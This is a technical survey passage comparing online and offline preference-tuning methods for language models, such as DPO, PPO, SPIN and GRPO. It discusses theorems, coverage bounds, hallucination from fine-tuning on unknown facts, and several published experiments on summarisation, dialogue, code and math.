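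The third theorem concerns self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains on pairs made from a demonstration and one of the model's own samples, with the demonstration always the winner. With a linear loss, SPIN's expected update equals the SFT update exactly, so the online samples add only noise. The term that lowers the probability of the model's own samples averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. This theorem assumes nothing about what the network can represent, but it does depend on the linear loss. DPO's logistic loss weights some pairs more than others, so the cancellation no longer follows.

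The table lists what the theorems assume and how each assumption fares in practice.

| Assumption | Where the theorems use it | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | RLHF against offline likelihood; RLHF against DPO | Fails: training often stops after one pass over the data |
| A single best solution | The proofs of both; without it, the two routes share a set of optima | Fails when the data leave out some responses, so the two routes can end at different optima |
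| Same functions for reward model and policy | Both | Roughly holds when both start from the same network; fails when they differ in size or when developers limit the rewards |
| Realisability | RLHF against DPO | Unlikely to hold exactly |
| Linear loss | Self-play fine-tuning against SFT | Fails for the usual logistic loss |

InstructGPT clearly broke the third assumption, since its reward model was far smaller than its largest policy. The theorems also use the standard model of preferences, which gives each response a single score and is often criticized because real groups of raters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This flaw matters less, since both routes fit the same model and the flaw alone gives neither an advantage.

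Mismatched networks can't fully explain the gap, because online training still did better when Swamy and colleagues built policies and reward models from the same starting model and data. They explain this with a further theorem, which again requires realisability. If the first stage considers only simple reward functions, RLHF is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the smaller set of policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. Searching this smaller set should help when judging a response is simpler than writing one (the generation-verification gap), and the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version describes the benefit as needing less data. This doesn't contradict the information-loss argument, because the bias towards simple reward functions adds an assumption about which explanation of the comparisons is right, and the comparisons don't contain that assumption.

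In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman, Levine and Kumar (2025) conclude that, on reasoning problems, methods that use verification or RL scale better with test-time compute (the computation a model spends on producing an answer) than methods that use neither. Swamy and colleagues cite the paper as further evidence that learning to judge can be easier than learning to generate. The comparison puts RL in the same group as other methods that use verification, and it doesn't separate online from offline training, so the result doesn't by itself favour RL over every simpler method that uses a verifier.

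### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap by what the comparisons leave out. They assume that the responses in the data come from the reference model. The data cover a policy $\pi$ well if there is a modest number $C$ such that, for every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

Global coverage requires this for every possible policy, including one that always gives the reference model's least likely response. Language models can meet this condition, but only with a $C$ too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible responses of 53 tokens, the length limit in the summarisation experiments of Song and colleagues. The least likely of them has a probability of at most $10^{-249}$, so $C$ must be at least $10^{249}$.

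Local coverage requires the inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implied rewards on responses like those in the data and $C$ is the global coverage constant. The bound for RLHF has the same form but uses the smaller, local constant.

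Local coverage is enough for RLHF because its policy can't move very far from the reference model. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the objective as the reference model, so the KL penalty can't exceed the gain in reward. If the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$ and the KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO's implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, isn't bounded this way.

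An unseen response can therefore gain probability, as answer C did in the earlier DPO example, even when the implied rewards are almost right. Suppose there are two ordinary responses and a terrible one that has a reference probability of zero and never appears in the data. If DPO's implied reward is 0.05 too low for each ordinary response, the difference between those two rewards is still exactly right, so this policy has the same DPO loss as the best one. But the probabilities of both ordinary responses are too small by a factor of $e^{-0.05/\beta}$, and the terrible response gets the remaining probability, which is 10% at $\beta=0.5$ and 63% at $\beta=0.05$.

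In their version of this construction, Song and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is infinite. Real networks give every response some probability, so the infinite penalty is an idealisation, but the problem remains if the terrible response has a reference probability of one in a billion, because no realistic set of comparisons would include it. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal RLHF policy can't multiply any response's reference probability by more than $e^{4}$, or about 55. Even if the reward model mistakenly gives the terrible response the top score, its probability stays below one in ten million. At $\beta=0.05$, the limit is $e^{40}$, which is too large to protect against such a mistake. Song and colleagues also warn that a bounded KL divergence can still allow enormous changes in the probability of individual responses.

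This also explains why the coverage result doesn't contradict the equivalence theorems. Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores, which is common practice, but not DPO's implied rewards, so the two methods search different sets of functions. They acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model's scores were unlimited.

The proof shows only that a bad policy can fit the data, not that training will produce one. Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 unrelated responses, half of which never appeared in the comparisons. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although the comparisons contained no evidence about their quality.

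However, language models treat responses with shared features as related, which can make extrapolation useful. Suppose response B's features lie halfway between those of A and C, and B beats A in the data. A model that scores responses by a weighted sum of their features will then rank C above both. With true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10 for A, B and C, a uniform starting policy and $\beta=5$, the optimum lowers A from 33% to 11% and B to 26%, while C rises to 64%. The example printed in the paper supports this conclusion only if its two reward weights are swapped. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, both RL and DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the average log probability of the preferred responses fell. Other researchers have observed that DPO can make both responses in its training pairs less likely. This isn't necessarily a fault,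 because it depends on whether the probability moves to better or worse responses.

If poor control of the KL divergence is the problem, fresh samples should help even if they aren't scored. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty calculated on the current policy's responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

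HyPO still did worse than PPO, so coverage seems to account for only part of the gap. Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function may also generalise better. Swamy and colleagues add that SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for diverging from the reference model, performs well on several benchmarks, which is hard to explain if weak regularisation is DPO's main problem.

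### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Sampling from a model adds no information about human preferences, but it does show something about the model, including which questions it can answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this to argue for RL in a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder. He pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report a fact in the graph. But if the name of the Han Solo spin-off film is missing, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to answer confidently even when the graph lacks the fact.

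Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that SFT will inevitably include facts the model doesn't know, because the person writing a demonstration can't see what it knows. The model might just memorise these facts, which does little harm. But developers want it to generalise, and these examples teach it to make things up. In RL, the model might guess at first and sometimes be right, but over many questions its invented answers would get low scores.

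Goldberg claimed that knowledge-seeking questions therefore require RL, but he used "RL" to mean any method that uses an external score, which would include rejection-sampling fine-tuning. His argument is about scoring the model's own answers, and it doesn't establish whether PPO is better than filtering them.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the best test of the claim about SFT in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They built factual questions from Wikidata and put each one to Google's PaLM 2-S base model using ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected the model's top answer and 16 random ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then ran SFT on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and measured accuracy on separate questions.

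The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and accuracy suffered mostly after it had learned them. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on all test questions was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. When the training set instead contained facts that the original model sometimes got right, overall accuracy hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.2%. Across all the mixtures, a linear formula based on the shares of known and unknown facts learned explained 86% of the variation in accuracy, with unknown facts lowering accuracy by about as much as known facts raised it.

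These results support Schulman's premise that SFT on unknown facts does damage, but not the conclusion that RL is the only remedy. Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the damage by stopping training early or by removing the unknown examples. They also measured a slightly different effect. Schulman predicted that the model would make up answers to questions beyond its knowledge, whereas the most striking drop in accuracy was on questions within it. The experiment didn't test whether the model would answer "I don't know."

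*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a finding closer to his prediction. When fine-tuned models can't answer a question, they imitate the responses that were paired with unknown examples in training. This suggests a supervised remedy, which is to pair those examples with "I don't know."

The other half of the argument, that RL discourages fabrication, depends on how answers are scored. Commenters on Goldberg's post pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT models hallucinated less than the RL models. One replied that this was true only of the largest model. Schulman acknowledged that human raters reward what sounds convincing and may lack the information to check it. A reward model trained on their rankings also doesn't indicate how much more accurate one answer is than another.

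Even a perfect check of correctness can encourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right gains on average from answering only if $p>c/(1+c)$. With $c=3$, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With $c=0$, the usual right-or-wrong reward, any guess with some chance of success beats abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) reports this behaviour in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which almost never expressed uncertainty after either SFT or RL with a binary reward. RL with a redesigned reward produced the lowest hallucination rate of the methods compared and kept accuracy competitive. Goldberg had anticipated the need for such a reward. He also noted that RL can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, and suggested using SFT first to introduce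 the phrase.

SFT can also take the model's knowledge into account, if developers measure it first. R-Tuning, described in *KARL* (2026), samples several answers to each question and replaces the target with "I don't know" where the model seems uncertain. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) rewrites the factual content of training answers to match the model's existing knowledge. The rewriting reduced hallucinations in Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B without clear losses on general benchmarks. The models also got better at refusing unanswerable questions, but they covered fewer facts and refused more questions that they could have answered. In the same comparison, FLAME, which relies on text the model generates itself, did no better than standard SFT, so using the model's own text isn't enough by itself.

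The sound part of Schulman's argument is that training data should depend on what each model knows. RL does this automatically because it scores the model's own attempts. SFT requires each model to be questioned separately, and *Stick to What You Know* says its current procedure is too expensive for large instruction-tuning data sets.

### Compounding errors

A similar mismatch is a standard concern in imitation learning, where a machine learns to copy an expert's actions. A self-driving car trained only on good driving has no examples of how to recover after drifting towards the kerb. One small mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is likely to make another. If the chance of a first mistake is $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps and the car never recovers, the expected number of bad steps is roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$. If it recovers at once, the number is $\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon=0.001$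 and 100 steps, that is about five bad steps compared with 0.1. Training on the learner's own mistakes can therefore greatly reduce the number of bad steps, even when the error rate is low.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to text, at least for ordinary language models, because a model can't delete a token it has already written. A false statement in a short summary stays there whatever the model writes next, whereas a car can steer back to the middle of the road. On this view, learning to recover would help only if the model could backtrack.

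That objection is strong for short responses judged as a whole but much weaker for long reasoning, where a model can write that an earlier step was wrong and start again. If a verifier checks only the final answer, the abandoned step makes the response longer but does not lower its score. Fixed demonstrations can also include corrections, though these correct the writers' mistakes, which may differ from the model's.

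Even where errors compound, they can be corrected without RL. In the classic solution from imitation learning, the learner acts, an expert labels the correct action in each situation it reaches, and the learner then trains on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. On-policy distillation works the same way, with a teacher model in place of the expert.

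## Experiments with human preference data

According to the equivalence theorems, online and offline preference tuning should perform equally well under ideal conditions. In early 2024, it was hard to tell how they compared in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained ChatGPT and Claude with PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming tasks, using models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

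### PPO against DPO

The dialogue test used Llama 2 7B and HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30% of the time, and called the rest ties. The test also included iterative DPO. In each round, the model writes new responses, a learned reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. PPO's lead over this version was narrower, at 36% to 28%. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. By that measure, training on new responses closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO without changing the DPO loss.

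The safety test shows more of what was going on. SafeRLHF contains over 30,000 pairs of responses, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the labels into one preference. If both responses were safe, the more helpful one won, and otherwise the safer one did. They then varied the data and the starting model for DPO:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
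|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Extra SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, after four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| SFT on general instructions, then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
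| Extra SFT on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Helpfulness here is relative to Beaver, a model released with the data set.

DPO performed poorly at first because the responses in the preference pairs were unlike what the model would write. Extra SFT on the data set's safe responses reduced this mismatch by changing the model, while iterative DPO did so by changing the pairs. Both raised the safety rate, as the coverage argument would predict. Iterative DPO reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

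The helpfulness results are harder to interpret because only pairs in which both responses are safe are labelled by helpfulness, and removing them leaves DPO with no helpfulness labels to learn from. The paper's main comparison uses the DPO scores from this filtered version, which may make PPO's advantage in helpfulness look larger. Even so, iterative DPO's helpfulness score stayed near −3 in every round, while PPO was both safe and helpful, so fresh samples alone don't explain the difference.

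PPO's results on code depended heavily on its settings. They were measured on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, using pass@5, the share of problems for which at least one of five sampled programs is correct. On the introductory problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model scored 38.6% after SFT, but PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Testing only the first configuration would have suggested that PPO makes the model worse at code. In dialogue, the same three changes raised the reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718. The paper's ablation varies PPO's settings but mostly varies the data for DPO, so DPO may have had less chance to improve.

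Iterative DPO did worse than SFT on APPS at all three model sizes, scoring 34.2% on the introductory problems with the largest model. PPO's advantage over SFT also depended on size. With 7 billion parameters, PPO scored 29.4% and SFT 30.0%. On CodeContests, a harder set, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that did well on the public tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The ordinary DPO model, which was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the data set rather than on its own attempts, had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. Such a complete collapse suggests unstable training more than a limit on what the DPO loss can learn, and online DPO matched an RL algorithm in later experiments on mathematics.

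PPO and DPO differ in their loss, their source of responses and their use of a reward model, so we can't tell from these comparisons which difference matters. Two other studies from 2024 looked more closely at online data. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues, also found that online methods did better. According to Swamy and colleagues, the study ruled out other explanations and concluded that samples from the current policy are useful in themselves. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, argued that online methods have the advantage when the responses a reward model rates highest lie outside the preference data.

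### The same loss with different data

Swamy and colleagues removed the most obvious confounder by using the DPO loss for both the online and the offline runs, so neither involves a policy gradient. The task was to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens, with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The team first trained each model with SFT on 117,000 examples and then, for offline DPO, for one pass on about 93,000 human comparisons.

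For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a score. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as the preferred and rejected responses. All the DPO runs used the same settings, and the team spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO, which scored well above earlier published results. GPT-4o compared the summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives the average win rate over three training runs.

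| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes when both started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. The last row is the most relevant to whether RL adds anything after preference tuning. Online DPO improved models already trained with offline DPO by 9.6 points at the smaller size and 4.5 at the larger, without new human judgments. A second pass of offline DPO added only 2.5 points to the smaller model, so extra training steps explain little of the gain. For the larger model, though, running offline DPO before online DPO was no better than applying online DPO directly to the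 SFT model.

GPT-4o, the judge, might have been biased towards the outputs of online training. To check, Swamy and colleagues also calculated the objective that both methods are supposed to optimise, which combines fit to the human comparisons with a penalty for drift. Online DPO improved the offline model on this measure too, which does not use GPT-4o.

Their 2025 preprint also repeats the comparison with smaller fractions of the preference data. Starting from the SFT model, online DPO kept a lead of roughly 10 to 12 points over offline DPO as the data grew. The table, which comes from the ICLR 2026 version, shows a six-point lead from the same starting point, so the exact size of the lead is less informative than the fact that it held steady. If offline DPO trailed only because it had too little data, the lead should have begun to shrink.

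These experiments use "online" in a weaker sense than usual. To save computing power, the team sampled all the summaries once from the starting model before training. The online run from SFT therefore used a fixed data set, though one made of the model's own responses and scored by a reward model. It also trained on the best and worst of 25 summaries, while the human comparisons used whatever pairs the raters were shown. Any of these differences could contribute to the six-point gap. Only the run that starts from offline DPO draws new samples from an improved policy, and it does so once.

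### Six explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the online advantage and tried to find evidence against each.

They reject Tang and colleagues' conclusion that online samples are valuable in themselves, because sampling adds no information about human preferences. Sampling may still be the only practical way to find the policy that a reward model favours, since nobody can calculate that policy directly for a real language model.

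Another possibility is that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. The coverage results showed that adding a penalty on fresh samples helps DPO but doesn't close the gap to PPO. Swamy and colleagues note that online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference model hardly matters, and that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. The shared regulariser is weaker evidence than it sounds, because DPO penalises drift only through the responses in its pairs, so the same formula restrains a policy better when the policy generated those responses. Swamy and colleagues consider poor regularisation a contributing factor that can't be the whole explanation.

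Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem. Both runs minimise the same loss, so any difference in difficulty would have to come from the data, and more samples should then help further. The team added the prompts from the SFT data to the online run, nearly tripling its training set. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one, so it is unlikely that the online runs won simply by having more redundant data.

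A fourth explanation is that reward models can make better use of varied data than policies can. The human comparisons included summaries from many different models. To test this explanation, the team built a narrower dataset, in which the 1.4B SFT model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. If variety explained the online advantage, that advantage should have shrunk. With this data, offline DPO scored 56.8%, online DPO starting from the SFT model scored 58.8%, and online DPO starting from the offline model scored 65.2%.

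Swamy and colleagues emphasise the 8.4-point gain in the last of these runs, which counts against the variety explanation. Once the offline pairs also came from the SFT model, the online lead from the same starting point fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. The labels had changed as well, and GPT-4o was now both labeller and judge, which probably helped offline DPO. Still, the result fits the view that much of the original gap came from where the training responses came from. Replacing GPT-4o's labels with a reward model's improved results only slightly, far less than drawing new samples from a better policy.

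The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar responses. The team trained three kinds of judge on the same comparisons: an ordinary reward model, the reward implied by a DPO policy, and the reward implied by a policy trained without a reference model. On held-out human comparisons, the 1.4B versions had likelihoods of 0.593, 0.526 and 0.567 respectively, where 0.5 is chance. These numbers alone would be weak evidence, because likelihood depends on the size of the score differences as well as on whether they have the right sign, and because the reward model's learning rate was ten times the others'.

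A best-of-N test, which depends only on the order of the scores, gave the same result. Each model picked the best of up to 25 summaries. With enough candidates, the ordinary reward model's choices won most often, followed by those of the policy trained without a reference model and then those of the DPO policy. Filtering a DPO policy's samples with its own implied reward could also improve its output, but a separate reward model worked better.

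So reward models seem to generalise better. Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because two networks with the same starting point and training data have no obvious reason to differ, even on familiar responses. Their sixth explanation is meant to account for the difference.

### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the sixth explanation, the generation-verification gap. On many tasks, judging a response is simpler than writing one. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check.

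Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. They can therefore learn a good reward model from fewer comparisons than they would need to learn a good policy directly. RL then looks for the policy that scores highest under that reward model. This two-step procedure considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas DPO has to choose among all policies with the same limited data.

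In a maze, for example, a judge can be learned from people's preference for paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall. Learning a policy directly, however, requires evidence about which way to turn in every cell. A learner with the judge can work out the turns by trying paths and scoring them.

DPO also learns a reward function of a kind, since its policy implies one, so it isn't obvious why it should miss out on the simpler problem. The trouble is the form in which DPO has to express that reward. A language model chooses one token at a time. With a uniform reference model and $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the next token $a$, after the text so far $s$, a probability proportional to

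$$\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ (s,a)} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

The sum runs over every complete response that could follow. Suppose a response has only two tokens. If it opens with A, the two endings have rewards of 2 and 0, and if it opens with B, both endings have a reward of 1. The sums are $e^2+1\approx 8.39$ for A and $2e\approx 5.44$ for B, so the best policy opens with A 61% of the time, even though the average reward is the same after A and B. A judge only needs to score the four finished responses, but the policy's probabilities for the first token have to account for the ending after A that has a reward of 2. With 53 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum for the first token has about $10^{244}$ terms, so the network has to learn a compact approximation of it.

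Swamy and colleagues found indirect evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose among summaries written by policies of different sizes. Larger policies wrote noticeably better summaries, but a small reward model chose about as well as a large one, even among summaries from the 6.9B policy. The smallest reward model seems big enough to judge summaries about as well as the preference data allow.

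If this explanation is right, online training should have no advantage on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. The team tried to create such a task in two ways.

In one test, the 1.4B model wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens. Planning ahead matters much less in such a short response, so the policy becomes nearly as simple as the judge. GPT-4o generated the training pairs, preferences and reference summaries because no human data existed for this task. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%.

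The other test made judging harder. The team ranked summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference that the model can't see. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden reference for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it as their summary. The model scored 0.354 after offline DPO. A round of online DPO barely changed the score, to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358, so the model still had room to improve after the first pass.

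Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. A five-token limit also shrinks the number of possible responses from about $10^{249}$ to $10^{23}$, which leaves less room for a policy to drift onto responses that the data don't cover, so the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap on short summaries. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to infer references it had never seen, and a reward model whose scores are mostly guesswork won't help any method that relies on it. These tests show that the online advantage depends on having a good, learnable reward model. They are weaker evidence that the relative complexity of judging and writing creates that advantage.

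The steady 10-to-12-point lead is also a weak test of the explanation. Swamy and colleagues expect the lead to disappear with unlimited comparisons, because there would eventually be enough data to learn how to write as well as how to judge. They take its persistence to mean that summarisation needs far more data than they had. That may be right, but a shrinking lead would also have fit their explanation. They claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the alternatives.

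This explanation is more compatible with the value of fresh samples than the list of hypotheses implies. It concerns why the policy favoured by a reward model is worth finding, whereas sampling is how a training run finds it. One batch from an old policy may not be enough to reach that policy, which would explain why the second, fresher batch in the narrow-data test helped so much more than the relabelled first one.

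The evidence is also limited in scope. All of these experiments used one kind of task, summarising forum posts, with trained policies of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Most of the results depend on GPT-4o's judgments, and in two of the tests it also supplied the training preferences. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger online advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations over many turns or agents that carry out work, but they didn't test any such tasks.

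### How fresh the samples need to be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Meta, measured the effect of freshness on its own, with a larger model. The team used one copy of the model to write responses while training another, and varied how often the first received the second's latest parameters. Fully online training refreshes the writing copy after every update, semi-online DPO refreshes it every 5, 10 or 100 updates, and the team's offline runs set its parameters only once, before training started.

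The offline DPO in the Meta experiments is therefore nearly the same procedure that Swamy and colleagues call online DPO from SFT. In both, the starting model writes all the responses in advance, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. The summarisation experiments measure the effect of replacing a fixed set of human comparisons with the model's own scored responses, and the Meta experiments measure the further effect of updating those responses during training.

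The team started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. For open-ended requests, they took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and scored the responses with Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. They compared DPO at each refresh rate with fully online GRPO.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
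|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | too unstable | too unstable | 58.9 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 | not reported |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test how models respond to open-ended requests. GPT-4-1106 judged the responses for the AlpacaEval column, and GPT-4o judged those for the Arena-Hard column. The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judge's preference for long answers. MATH500 gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem. The maths and open-ended columns come from separately trained models.

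Online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, scored 30 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval, 12 points higher on Arena-Hard and 5 points higher on MATH500. Switching from online DPO to GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score by 8 points, raised the Arena-Hard score by 4 and made no clear difference on MATH500.

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one. On open-ended requests, refreshing every five or ten updates also came close to fully online training on most measures. The exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where refreshing every ten updates recovered less than half of the online advantage, compared with more than 90% when GPT-4-1106 was the judge. With only 1,000 prompts, 32 updates amounted to a full pass through the data, and refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use. How old a sample can be and still help probably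 depends on how quickly the policy is changing, so these intervals may not carry over to other settings.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether DPO wastes information by using just one correct and one incorrect response to each maths problem. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to this version of DPO. For mathematics, at least, the model seems to benefit equally from a batch of fresh, scored responses whichever of these losses is used.

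These results suggest that PPO beat ordinary DPO in the 2024 comparisons more because of its better source of data than because of its different loss. Developers who prefer DPO can keep using it and refresh the responses during training. Semi-online training also saves time, because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update. DPO needs only two responses per prompt in memory during the training step, while GRPO needs the whole group.

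Online DPO gives up some of the simplicity that made DPO popular, because it needs a scorer and repeated sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues also often saw training suddenly diverge, though this was less common when they increased Adam's epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser. In mathematics, responses could collapse to very short ones if the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed. Similar problems may have contributed to DPO's failures on code in 2024, when Xu and colleagues had fewer of these remedies available.

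The size of the gains on open-ended requests is uncertain. Responses tended to grow longer during training because the reward model favoured length, and the team used a length-adjusted score from the same reward model to choose which version of each model to evaluate. All the runs also started from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Athene had been trained on other data, so it brought in information about preferences that the starting model may never have received. The experiment therefore doesn't replicate Swamy and colleagues' finding that using the same comparisons a second time can improve a model.

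The team also tested a second stage of training on a model already tuned on preferences with online DPO. The first stage had raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 50.4 but lowered its MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A further round of online DPO on mathematics problems, scored by the answer checker, raised MATH500 to 54.7% and Arena-Hard to 62.3. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard rose because its prompts include mathematics and coding questions. When the model was trained on mathematics first and preferences second, Arena-Hard reached 61.2 but MATH500 fell to 33.3%. Training on both kinds of reward at once gave 57.3% on MATH500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

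A preference-tuned model can thus gain a good deal from another round of online training if that round uses a new kind of score. This experiment had no offline or filtered-SFT version of the second stage, so it can't show how much of the gain came from training online and how much from the answer checker.

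## Experiments with checkable answers

When a program can check the answers, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RL can use the same prompts and the same verifier. Experimenters can then test whether the steps RL adds (training on wrong answers and constantly drawing new samples) improve the model enough to justify the extra work.

### Where filtering keeps up

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with expert iteration, a repeated form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school math word problems. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote 96 solutions to every training question, and the team discarded the wrong and duplicate ones and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The table gives the percentage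 of test questions answered correctly with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token.

| Starting point and test | Expert iteration, 7B | PPO, 7B | Expert iteration, 13B | PPO, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT, GSM8K | 48 | 44 | 53 | 51 |
| Without SFT, GSM8K | 31 | 32 | 40 | 41 |
| Without SFT, SVAMP | 58 | 44 | 69 | 51 |

SFT alone scored 41% and 48% on GSM8K, so PPO and expert iteration both helped, and expert iteration usually helped more. After SFT, PPO reached its best score with about 60,000 responses, while expert iteration needed roughly ten times as many, although each took about a day to train. In the GSM8K runs without SFT, the team cut the number of solutions per question for expert iteration from 96 to 4. It then needed no more samples than PPO, but its accuracy fell by a few points, which would put it slightly behind PPO.

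Havrilla and colleagues attribute the similar results to weak exploration. After a light round of SFT, the 7B model solved 76% of GSM8K questions at least once in 96 tries, and neither PPO nor expert iteration raised that figure above about 80%. If both methods mostly reinforce solutions that the starting model already produces, they have little room to differ. Earlier studies had found that PPO outperformed expert iteration in preference tuning. The paper suggests that PPO's clipping and KL penalty keep the model from exploiting an unreliable reward model, which matters less when a program checks the answer.

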